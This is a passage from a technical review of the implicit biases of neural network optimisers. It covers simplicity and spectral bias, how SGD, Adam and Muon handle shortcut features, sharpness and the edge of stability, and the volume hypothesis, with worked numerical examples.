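The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks trained with infinitely small steps, and results for deeper networks are less complete. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how gradient descent leaves the saddle at the origin. Along the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, though this bound is only 2 at layer 16. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes similar stages when attention is trained from small weights.

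### Three meanings of "simple"

Researchers call this kind of ordering a *simplicity bias*, but they use "simple" for several properties. An optimiser can lose its bias toward one of them and keep its bias toward another.

Low rank matters most in matrix factorisation. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known and all equal 1. Any fourth entry fits the data, but only a 1 gives the matrix rank 1. Gradient descent from tiny weights ends close to the rank-1 solution, because the first direction to grow can fit all three known entries by itself, which leaves almost no gradient to make a second direction grow.

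Gunasekar and others (2017) observed this preference in larger problems. Their factors were wide enough to produce a matrix of any rank, but gradient descent from small weights still found solutions with nearly the smallest nuclear norm. This was the evidence behind the conjecture to which Razin and Cohen later found a counterexample. Arora and others (2019) showed that additional layers strengthen the preference for low rank. With L layers, each singular value follows

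du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

as Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, also derive. With L = 2 this is the equation from the two-layer example. From u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a feature with s = 1 is half learned at t = 6.9 with two layers but only at about t = 99 with three.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found a related effect in classification. They trained linear networks of increasing depth to separate ten classes, with five random starts at each depth. They used cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, and no explicit regularisation. The effective rank of the outputs fell as depth increased. For matrices of the same norm, the product shrinks less when their rank is low. If a matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values, each is 1/√r, and the product of five such matrices, when aligned,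 has norm 1/r². This is 0.25 for rank 2 and 0.012 for rank 9, the rank of the arrangement that spaces ten classes most evenly. Low rank can therefore give a wider margin for weights of the same size. Garrod and colleagues suspect that low rank also generalises worse, because it raises the network's confidence but reduces the angles between classes. They also prove that random starting weights in a sufficiently wide network push early training towards the high-rank arrangement.

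Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first, where a simple function is one made of low frequencies, so its output changes slowly as the input changes. *Spectral methods* (2026) recounts that groups led by Rahaman and by Xu discovered this bias independently. Rahaman's group measured how much of each frequency a ReLU network had learned during training and found that it matched the target's low frequencies before its high ones. Random changes to the weights also disturbed the low frequencies less than the high ones.

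The usual explanation comes from certain very wide networks, where training behaves like regression on fixed features. The error in pattern k shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλ_k t), where λ_k is an eigenvalue of the network's kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. A pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to learn. This explanation doesn't involve saddle points, so the ordering can persist when large starting weights have removed the plateaus. It also seems to persist when the optimiser changes. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) describes high frequencies lagging by orders of magnitude with Adam and Muon too, and proposes a method that uses curvature to reduce the lag.

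A function can also be simple because it is close to a linear classifier. Nakkiran and others (2019) compared networks during training with the best linear classifier for the same task. The networks' predictions at first closely matched the linear classifier's, and improved only later, when the networks used more complex features. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) similarly finds that networks use averages and pairwise correlations in the data before more complex statistics. Some networks never use the complex features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks relied on the simplest feature alone when every feature predicted the label perfectly.

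### What spectral descent changes

*Spectral descent* is ideal Muon without momentum, and it is easier to analyse. It gives every direction of an update the same size, so in the two-layer example the weights a and b grow at speed 1 until their product reaches s. Starting from almost zero, the strength is

u(t) = min(t², s)

Both features grow at the same rate, and the weaker one finishes first because its final value is smaller. Each feature finishes at t = √s, which is 1 for the weak feature and 2 for the strong one.

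| t | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral descent, s = 4 | Spectral descent, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 3.45 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

The table shows the order in which each method learns features. It can't be used to compare the methods' speeds, because their step sizes are on different scales. Spectral descent avoids the plateau because its steps do not shrink when the gradient becomes small near a saddle.

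Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, proved this equal growth first for one layer and then for deeper linear networks. When training starts from very small weights, the time needed to finish learning a feature of strength s in a network with L layers is proportional to s^(1/L). A feature of strength 4 therefore takes 4 times as long as one of strength 1 with one layer, 2 times as long with two, and 1.41 times as long with four. In their model, rare classes correspond to the weaker features. If training stops early, spectral descent has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient descent, but both methods eventually converge to the same solution.

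Sabanayagam and Lucey show that it is too simple to say spectral descent lacks a low-rank bias. Ideal Muon removes directions that the data do not support as quickly as it learns weak features that they do. For example, suppose a direction in a two-layer network has a target of zero and a starting strength u of 0.01. Under gradient descent, du/dt = −2u², so the strength takes until t = 50 to halve. Ideal Muon reduces each layer's weight from 0.1 to zero by t = 0.1.

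Other optimisers fall between gradient descent and spectral descent. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, follows the same equations as spectral descent when all the weight matrices are diagonal. The small constant in Adam's denominator makes growth slow again once gradients are small enough. Like gradient descent, Shampoo is slow to learn weak features at first, but it catches up as it accumulates past gradients.

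### Where SGD finds the better solution

Dragutinović and colleagues built three tests to check whether the order in which a network learns features affects what it ends up computing. This matters when choosing an optimiser, because if the order affected only training speed, the fastest optimiser would be the obvious choice.

In the first test, they added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, and its position identified the digit. A network could therefore classify the training images by the digit's shape or by the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs and tested it on ordinary MNIST images without the added pixel. They also made conflicting images, in which the pixel indicated the digit before the one shown.

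The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer. On conflicting images, its final answers matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon-trained network's answers matched the pixel more often. A run of 100 epochs suggested that the SGD-trained network's reliance on shape was stable. The networks differed in which feature had more influence on their answers, but both had learned both features. A linear classifier fitted to each network's last hidden layer could recover either feature perfectly.

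The linear theory predicts that different optimisers learn features in different orders but reach the same endpoint when there is enough data for a unique solution. The convolutional network can fit the labels in more than one way. Once it fits them using the digit and the pixel together, little gradient remains to change how much it relies on each, which may be why an early reliance on one of them lasted. The Muon runs also used weight decay of 0.1, which weakens the comparison because their bias was not purely implicit.

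SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digit-only images during training than Muon when the pixel was faint, but the ranking reversed when Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter. Brightening the pixel also reversed the ranking when only 90% or 95% of training images contained it and they scored the networks on conflicting images instead. At the original brightness, Adam also did worse than SGD.

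The second test is a cleaner example of implicit bias because both methods fit the training data perfectly. It has seven input domains and seven output domains, which loosely represent sources such as text, images and sound. Each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task is to turn each number into a fixed output vector. Each domain has its own encoder or decoder, but all share a 64 × 64 hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 possible domain pairs, those that join input domain j to output domain j or j + 1.

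SGD found a shared solution that also worked on the 35 pairs absent from training. Its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, which is all the task requires. Spectral descent learned the 14 training pairs but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. SGD favours the shared solution because a shared representation receives gradient from many pairs at once, so it outgrows representations that serve a single pair. Spectral descent makes them all grow at the same rate, which removes that advantage.

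For the third test, they trained a small transformer, with two attention layers of two heads each, to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test was a step of −2. The SGD-trained transformer predicted the test sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, while the Muon-trained one did poorly. SGD's solution relied more on one head than on the other, whereas Muon's used both about equally. The result held when they left out −1 instead of −2, and when they used three or four heads in each layer.

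SGD's advantage in this test is fragile. SGD struggled when Dragutinović and colleagues reduced the rank of the heads from 12 to 8 or 4. Neither optimiser generalised to the missing step when they switched from squared loss to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that normally sit between attention layers. Language models normally include all three, so the test does not show that SGD would generalise better in training them. Adam and AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, also failed to learn the missing step.

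Reordering the training data did not help Muon under any of the four schedules tested. Letting AdamW update the weights in stages, first within one head and then in the next, helped it learn the missing step, though the result varied a lot with the learning rate. This is some evidence that gradual growth of the network's parts matters here, rather than some other property of SGD.

### Where Adam and Muon do better

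Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about Adam. Their theory concerns points in a plane, where one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is curved, but a vertical line separates the classes fairly well.

A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent provably ends up with the vertical line, while sign descent produces a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. For a hidden unit pointing to the right, the vertical pulls from the two clusters there nearly cancel, leaving only a small vertical gradient. Gradient descent therefore takes a small vertical step, but sign descent moves as far vertically as horizontally, however small that gradient is. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified linear loss. In experiments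 with finite data and the logistic loss, Adam also produced a bent boundary, but improved test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in two dimensions.

The differences were larger on data with a *shortcut feature*, one that predicts the label in training but not where the model is used. In one task, the digit 0 always came with a red patch in training and the digits 1 and 2 with a green one, and the colours were swapped in the test images. In another, called Dominoes, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of digit and vehicle.

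| Test | SGD, % | Adam, % |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, colours swapped | 66.6 | 86 |
| Dominoes, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Dominoes, worst group, digit replaced by black | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Dominoes, worst group, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |

In the patch task, the SGD-trained network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images and the Adam-trained network on 84%, so SGD's solution was also simpler in the sense of being closer to linear. In the Dominoes task, Adam reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not remove it. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71% or more for both networks, so both had learned much more about the vehicles than was apparent from their predictions. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on four benchmarks with natural images or text. However, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues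 caution that richer features are not always desirable and that a preference for simple ones can help on in-distribution data.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found similar benefits from Muon. They trained networks on coloured MNIST digits whose colour matched the label in 99% of the images. On the digits with unusual colours, networks trained with Muon improved sooner than those trained with sign descent or normalised gradient descent, both with momentum. On Dominoes, Muon consistently outperformed SGD, though Adam eventually caught up with Muon. When they fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, Muon did better than SGD on the worst-performing group but slightly worse than Adam.

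### When the shortcut is the stronger feature

These results are consistent if no single optimiser handles shortcuts best in every case. In a linear network, a feature's early growth depends on how much it varies as well as on how well it predicts the label. Doubling a pixel's brightness doubles its strength without making it more predictive. Gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, even if it isn't the one the user wants.

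In coloured MNIST, the shortcut, colour, is a stronger feature than shape. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues split the training images into principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation, and found that the largest corresponded to colour and the smaller ones to shape. Gradient descent should therefore learn colour first, which gives an advantage to an optimiser that learns both at similar rates. When the shortcut is a faint pixel, the digit's shape is plausibly the stronger feature, in which case SGD would learn the shortcut later.

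The brightness experiment is the best evidence for this explanation because changing only the strength of the shortcut reversed the optimisers' ranking. The benchmarks on which Adam and Muon do better mostly lie on one side of that reversal. The earlier claim that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse at handling shortcuts therefore looks too general, although the measurements behind it may well be right. There is still no reliable way to measure feature strength in a large non-linear network before training it. Principal components work for coloured digits, but they describe variation in the inputs and may miss which features a deep network learns easily.

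The same reasoning applies to weak features that are not shortcuts. In the seven-domain task, the weak features to hold back are the representations of individual pairs, but those for rare classes or rare words are often worth learning. When some CIFAR classes had 20 times as many images as others, Muon was more accurate on the rare classes, especially early in training. In small transformers trained on children's stories, Muon learned both frequent and rare words faster than SGD or Adam.

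Results from other small models are mixed. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) is a study that an AI system carried out and wrote up. It reports that Muon kept more singular directions active than AdamW in a small language model and reached a lower validation loss, but that AdamW did better in a small image transformer with a matched architecture and training budget.

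## Flat minima, step size and gradient noise

Much of the theory so far assumes tiny steps and gradients computed on the whole dataset. Practitioners use large steps and small random batches, and both affect which minima training can settle in.

### What a step size rules out

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1 and S = 5, the factor is 0.5 and the weights converge. With S = 50 it is −4, so weights that start 0.01 from the minimum jump to 0.04 on the other side, then to 0.16 on the first side. The weights move away from the minimum like this whenever S exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. In many dimensions, the same limit applies to the sharpness, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Gradient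 descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η unless it lands exactly on it.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that a minimum must satisfy the same limit to be stable under SGD, because the average SGD step is the gradient descent step. Satisfying the limit may not be sufficient, since batch noise can destabilise a minimum that is stable under full-batch training.

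In the linear model with two weights, every solution had sharpness 5, so the limit on sharpness allows all of them or none. In the squared-weight version, the sharpness at a solution (w₁, w₂) is 4w₁ + 16w₂, which is 40 at (0, 2.5) and 20 at (5, 0). Gradient descent with tiny steps and tiny starting weights led to (0, 2.5), but with η = 0.08 the limit is 25, so it can no longer settle there. It can settle only at solutions where w₂ is at most 0.625. Those solutions output at least 3.75 on the new input (1, 0), while (0, 2.5) outputs 0. A larger step size can therefore change the model's predictions as well as its training speed.

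Mulayoff and colleagues prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and squared loss. Such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces. If SGD with step size η can settle at f, and no bend in f coincides with a training point, then

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The integral adds up the changes of slope, and g gives more weight to bends near the middle of the training data. The proof shows that every set of weights that computes f has sharpness at least 1 plus twice the integral. Since the sharpness cannot exceed 2/η, the bound follows. Tripling the step size from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the right-hand side from 9.5 to 2.8. In an experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when gradient descent was already close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function. Outside the range of the training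 data, g is zero, so stability does not limit how sharply f can bend there.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, a tendency they call *progressive sharpening*. Once it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and hovered there or slightly above. The loss then went up and down from step to step but continued to fall over longer periods.

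In one run, a small fully connected network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the weights oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but the network kept learning. In another run, the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 once training had reached the edge. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300, which is good evidence that the step size had been limiting the sharpness.

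Training can avoid the edge of stability, but it then takes many more steps. In one experiment, the sharpness of a VGG network (a standard convolutional design) rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 during training on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,600 steps. With a step size of η = 0.16, training took 329 steps.

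With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again late in training. The second derivative of the logistic loss is 0.25 for an example on the decision boundary but only 0.007 when y w·x is 5, so the curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident, even if its predicted classes don't change.

### Why training does not diverge

The loss ½sx², with weights x and s, illustrates what prevents divergence. Every point with x = 0 and s positive is a minimum with curvature s, so the minima differ only in sharpness. The slope with respect to s is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the valley. When x bounces from side to side, its changes largely cancel, but s decreases at every step.

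With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If gradient descent starts at x = 0.1 and s = 21, the bounces grow for 35 steps, until |x| is about 1.5 and s has just dropped below 20. They then shrink, and s settles near 18.9. With infinitely small steps, s would have stayed almost exactly at 21.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this feedback is general. Suppose the weights lie a distance x along the top eigenvector u from a reference point w̄, where the sharpness is S. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

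∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The second term produces the oscillation and changes sign with x. The third does not, and it is the gradient of the sharpness itself, so a descent step also takes a small step towards lower sharpness. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the motion is approximately

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x,  y_new = y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is small, α pushes the sharpness up past the limit. The oscillations then grow until x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls below the limit, the oscillations shrink, and the cycle repeats. In effect, gradient descent minimises the loss subject to the constraint that the sharpness is at most 2/η. The proof covers the case where one eigenvalue is at the limit, and it assumes progressive sharpening, whose cause nobody has yet explained.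 Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, give a rigorous analysis of a simple function for which training ends with a sharpness just under 2/η.

In practice several eigenvalues often reach the limit together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by following only the average path. Averaging the expanded gradient removes the term in x but leaves the one in x², which gives the *central flow*

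dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². They find σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. Only one value does this, σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖², and the resulting flow is ordinary gradient flow with the part that would change the sharpness removed. A version with matrices handles any number of eigenvalues at the limit.

The derivation is informal, but they checked it by comparing gradient descent with the central flow on small versions of six architectures, including a transformer. In their examples the two stayed close in weight space, while gradient flow drifted away. Predictions were somewhat less accurate with cross-entropy loss, and the theory doesn't yet cover random batches. It extends to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp's oscillations also steer it towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

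### What a finite step adds before the edge

A finite step also changes the path when the sharpness is well below the limit. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, up to smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent moves them by −η∇L. The difference, −½η²H∇L, is what gradient flow would add if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes. Barrett and Dherin therefore proposed that gradient descent with step size η approximately follows gradient flow on

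L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

They called this effect *implicit gradient regularisation*. On the quadratic with S = 5 and η = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies x by 0.5. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.607, and gradient flow with the penalty multiplies it by 0.535, which is much closer to 0.5. With S = 50, a gradient descent step multiplies x by −4. Neither flow can produce a negative factor, because a smooth flow never crosses the minimum.

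The central-flows experiments showed the same division in neural networks. The penalty improved an already good approximation below the edge of stability but failed at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose. The gradient is zero at every interpolating solution, so the penalty is also zero there and cannot directly favor one of these solutions over another. It can only influence which one training reaches by changing the path.

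### What noise adds

Noise can move the weights even after they have reached a set of minima. Take again the network with two weights in sequence, whose loss is ½(uv − 1)². If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, one step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. Multiplying out gives

u²_new − v²_new = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

as Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, derive. Each step shrinks the imbalance between the weights by an amount of order η². Gradient flow never changes the imbalance at all, however long it runs.

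Adding fresh random noise to the label at every step makes g about ±1 even when uv = 1. With η = 0.01 and a start at (4, ¼), where the sharpness u² + v² is 16.1, the imbalance halves in a little under 7,000 steps while the product stays around 1. By then the sharpness has fallen to about 8, and the weights continue drifting towards (1, 1), where it is 2. Aladrah and colleagues cite work by Blanc and others and by Damian and others showing that label noise favours flatter solutions more generally.

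Without label noise, the drift stops once the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero and so is the gradient of any batch. Ordinary batch noise can therefore act only before the network reaches an exact fit, or when none is possible, as in language modelling. In this small network the drift doesn't affect predictions, since (4, ¼) and (1, 1) compute the same function. When solutions compute different functions, as in the squared-weight model, a preference for flatness can change the predictions.

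Under SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a single value. But Cohen and colleagues observed, in line with earlier work, that larger steps and smaller batches both keep the sharpness lower.

### Training without batch noise

Using the whole dataset at every step removes batch noise but keeps the stability limit, the edge of stability and the finite-step penalty. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 with full batches and matched the performance of a well-tuned SGD baseline after replacing SGD's implicit regularisation with explicit regularisation. Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. But because they added terms to the loss, the result does not show that the implicit bias of full-batch training is enough by itself.

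It is also unclear why such terms help. One of them, a penalty on the squared gradient norm, seems to support Barrett and Dherin's account, but Cohen and colleagues point out in the central-flows paper that adding this penalty explicitly also lowers the stability limit. On a quadratic, a penalty of (τ/4)‖∇L‖² changes the factor for each step from 1 − ηS to 1 − ηS − ½ητS². With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, training becomes unstable at a sharpness of about 78 instead of 200, and the sharpness of a network they trained this way did level off near 78. They suggest that any gain in accuracy might come from the lower sharpness and not from the penalty itself, but they did not test this hypothesis against accuracy.

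### Do flat minima generalise better?

These effects matter for new data only if flatness does. In the 1990s Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima should generalise better because their weights can be rounded without raising the loss much, so the network can be described with fewer digits. Interest grew after Keskar and others (2017) reported that larger batches led to sharper minima and higher test error. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) recounts this history. Jiang and others later compared more than 40 measures of complexity and, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), found that measures of sharpness were among the best predictors of generalisation. These are correlations, though, and batch size may affect generalisation in ways that don't involve sharpness.

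Dinh and others (2017) raised a more basic objection, that sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation because rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function. For the product uv, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same prediction on every input, but the first minimum has sharpness 2 and the second 100.01. Making u larger and v smaller in proportion raises the sharpness without limit. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers, so a network that generalises well always has a copy that generalises equally well at an arbitrarily sharp minimum.

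The usual reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along u is v², so multiplying it by u² gives (uv)², which is 1 at both minima. *Relative flatness* applies this idea to a layer by scaling blocks of the Hessian by products of the layer's weights. The *Fisher–Rao norm* instead uses the product of the weights and the gradient. Using such measures, researchers again found that flatter networks tended to generalise better.

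In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested whether this holds across training methods. They trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 from ten matched random starts. Some runs used augmentation, which randomly rotated and cropped the images. Others used *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which seeks flatter regions by taking each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. For both measures, higher values mean a sharper minimum.

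| Training | Training accuracy, % | Test accuracy, % | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 72.0 | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 100 | 79.4 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 88.6 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7 | 90.8 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate on test images. But the augmentation rows are only weak evidence against the idea that flatter minima generalise better, because those networks fit the original training images less well. Both measures tend to shrink as a network becomes more confident on its training examples, which could make the baseline look flat. The comparison between the baseline and SAM is cleaner because both reached full training accuracy, and there SAM found sharper minima that generalised better. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, SAM found slightly flatter minima than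 the baseline and again had better test accuracy. SAM's benefit therefore does not seem to depend on lowering these measures.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together made the minima sharper, but every network still classified all the test points correctly. A narrow gap between classes requires a precisely placed boundary, so the sharpness here reflected the function the networks had to learn, not a failure to generalise.

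Changing the amount of data gives an even clearer counterexample. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on between 60 and all 60,000 of the MNIST training images. They measured the flatness of each network's minimum on the loss for the same 60 images by moving the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and recording how far they could go before the loss exceeded 0.1. The networks trained on more data were at much sharper minima of this loss, but training on all the images gave 97.7% test accuracy, compared with 67.5% for training on 60.

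This does not contradict the batch-size evidence. With the dataset fixed, Fan, Sandlund and Ko also found that smaller batches and SAM led to flatter minima and better test accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled examples made the minima sharper still, and those networks generalised badly. So most sharp minima are probably poor, but some of the best solutions are sharp too, and training on little data rarely finds them. (The next section takes up how much of weight space each kind of solution fills.)

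Flatness did not track generalisation over time in their experiments on modular arithmetic either. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, test accuracy rose sharply at nearly constant training loss, while the region of low loss around the weights steadily shrank. Earlier studies suggest that such networks end up with a simple rule that uses the cyclic structure of the problem, so a rule that is simple to describe can evidently still need precise weights.

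Theory has not settled the question. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that a guarantee covering every minimum below a given level of curvature becomes vacuous if that level is too high. Flatness is a useful sign of a good solution when the dataset is fixed and the training methods are similar. It is unreliable across different datasets or training methods, and a single sharpness value on its own does not indicate whether a solution is good or bad.

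### Estimating the bias of a real network

Rudoler and colleagues try to measure the implicit bias of training, rather than guess that it favours flatness or small weights, using a method called *gradient matching*. They assume that the trained weights minimise L + R, where L is the training loss and R is an unknown regulariser, so ∇R = −∇L at those weights. They then propose a family of regularisers with adjustable coefficients, compute both gradients at the trained weights, and fit the coefficients by least squares.

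In the linear model with two weights, two steps from zero with η = 0.1 give weights of (0.75, 1.5) and −∇L = (1.25, 2.5). A penalty ½λ‖w‖² has gradient λw, which equals −∇L at λ = 1.67, so these weights also minimize the loss with that penalty added. The matching λ falls to 0.71 after three steps and approaches zero as training continues. Stopping early has the same effect here as weight decay, with a strength that depends on when training stops.

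Rudoler and colleagues confirmed this on larger linear regressions, where theory predicts a separate penalty strength for each direction in the data. By combining runs on several datasets, they recovered the full predicted matrix of coefficients. In deep ReLU networks trained with explicit penalties on the absolute and squared weights, the method recovered both strengths accurately when the penalties were moderate. Very weak penalties left too little signal, and very strong ones made the two penalties hard to tell apart.

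At an exact interpolating solution, however, ∇L is zero, so the method returns λ = 0 whether training ended at (1, 2) or at (3.4, 0.8). That result can't explain why training reached one solution rather than the other. A second version of the method compares each actual step along the training path with a reference step. Rudoler and colleagues applied it to tanh networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, using gradient flow as the reference, and recovered Barrett and Dherin's coefficient of η/4. This is a check that the estimator works, since the coefficient follows from the mathematics of small steps, but it does not show that the gradient penalty explains test accuracy.

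Their hardest test was *dropout*, which switches off random hidden units during training. Theory for linear models links dropout to a penalty on squared weights, so they fitted such a penalty to 480 networks trained on MNIST at various dropout rates. It explained little of the remaining gradient. For one configuration, they then retrained the networks from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted penalty. Median test accuracy was 97.85%, against 98.35% with dropout and 97.86% with neither. All of these networks fit every training example, so dropout had changed which solution training found, and a single penalty on weight size did not reproduce that change.

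## Does the bias come from gradient descent or from the network?

Gradient descent may generalise well because it picks good solutions from among many worse ones, or because most of the available solutions are good and almost any training method would find one. The *volume hypothesis*, which takes the second view, holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not. Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) and concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the network's architecture and that the implicit bias of SGD is a secondary effect.

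### Guess and check

Weight space is infinite, so a set of solutions has no definite share of it until we choose how to draw weights at random, for instance uniformly between −1 and 1. The set's volume is then the probability that a random draw lands in it.

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a procedure called *guess and check*. They drew every weight at random and repeated the draw until the network got all the training examples right. They used the training data only to decide whether to keep a draw, so the accepted network is a random sample from the interpolating solutions, weighted by volume. If SGD reaches a higher average test accuracy with the same architecture and data, the difference must come from which of those solutions SGD tends to find.

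Direct tests use only a handful of images because the computation they need grows quickly as examples are added. Labels chosen by coin flips match n two-class examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. The odds for real networks differ from these, but they also fall quickly.

In the linear model with two weights, guess and check has little bias toward any particular solution. Suppose it draws both weights uniformly between −5 and 5 and accepts any pair that fits the training example very closely. The accepted pairs are spread evenly along the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and their outputs on the new input (1, 0) range evenly from −5 to 5. Gradient descent starting from zero finds a pair that outputs 1 on this input. The volume hypothesis can be plausible for neural networks only because they map weights to functions much less evenly than the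 linear model does.

### Why random weights do not give random functions

Even a single unit shows this unevenness. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the unit output 0 on every input, four make it output 1 on every input, and the other 11 each produce a different function.

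Now suppose the training examples are (0, 0) and (1, 0), both labelled 0. Four functions fit them, one for each way of labelling (0, 1) and (1, 1). Drawing functions at random would produce each of the four a quarter of the time. Guess and check draws weights instead, and 12 of the 15 weight settings that fit the examples produce the function that always outputs 0, so it returns that function 80% of the time. This bias helps if 0 is always the right answer. If the right answer is 1 only when both inputs are 1, guess and check returns the correct function 1 time in 15.

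*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes similar results for larger networks. Valle-Pérez and others (2019) found that the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. Teney and others (2024) showed that most networks with random weights compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low and depends on the architecture. Mingard and others (2025) found a similar exponential pattern and showed that drawing weights in a "chaotic" regime weakens the bias towards simple functions and harms generalisation. Simplicity here is a property of the function a network computes before training, so it is distinct from the order in which gradient descent learns features.

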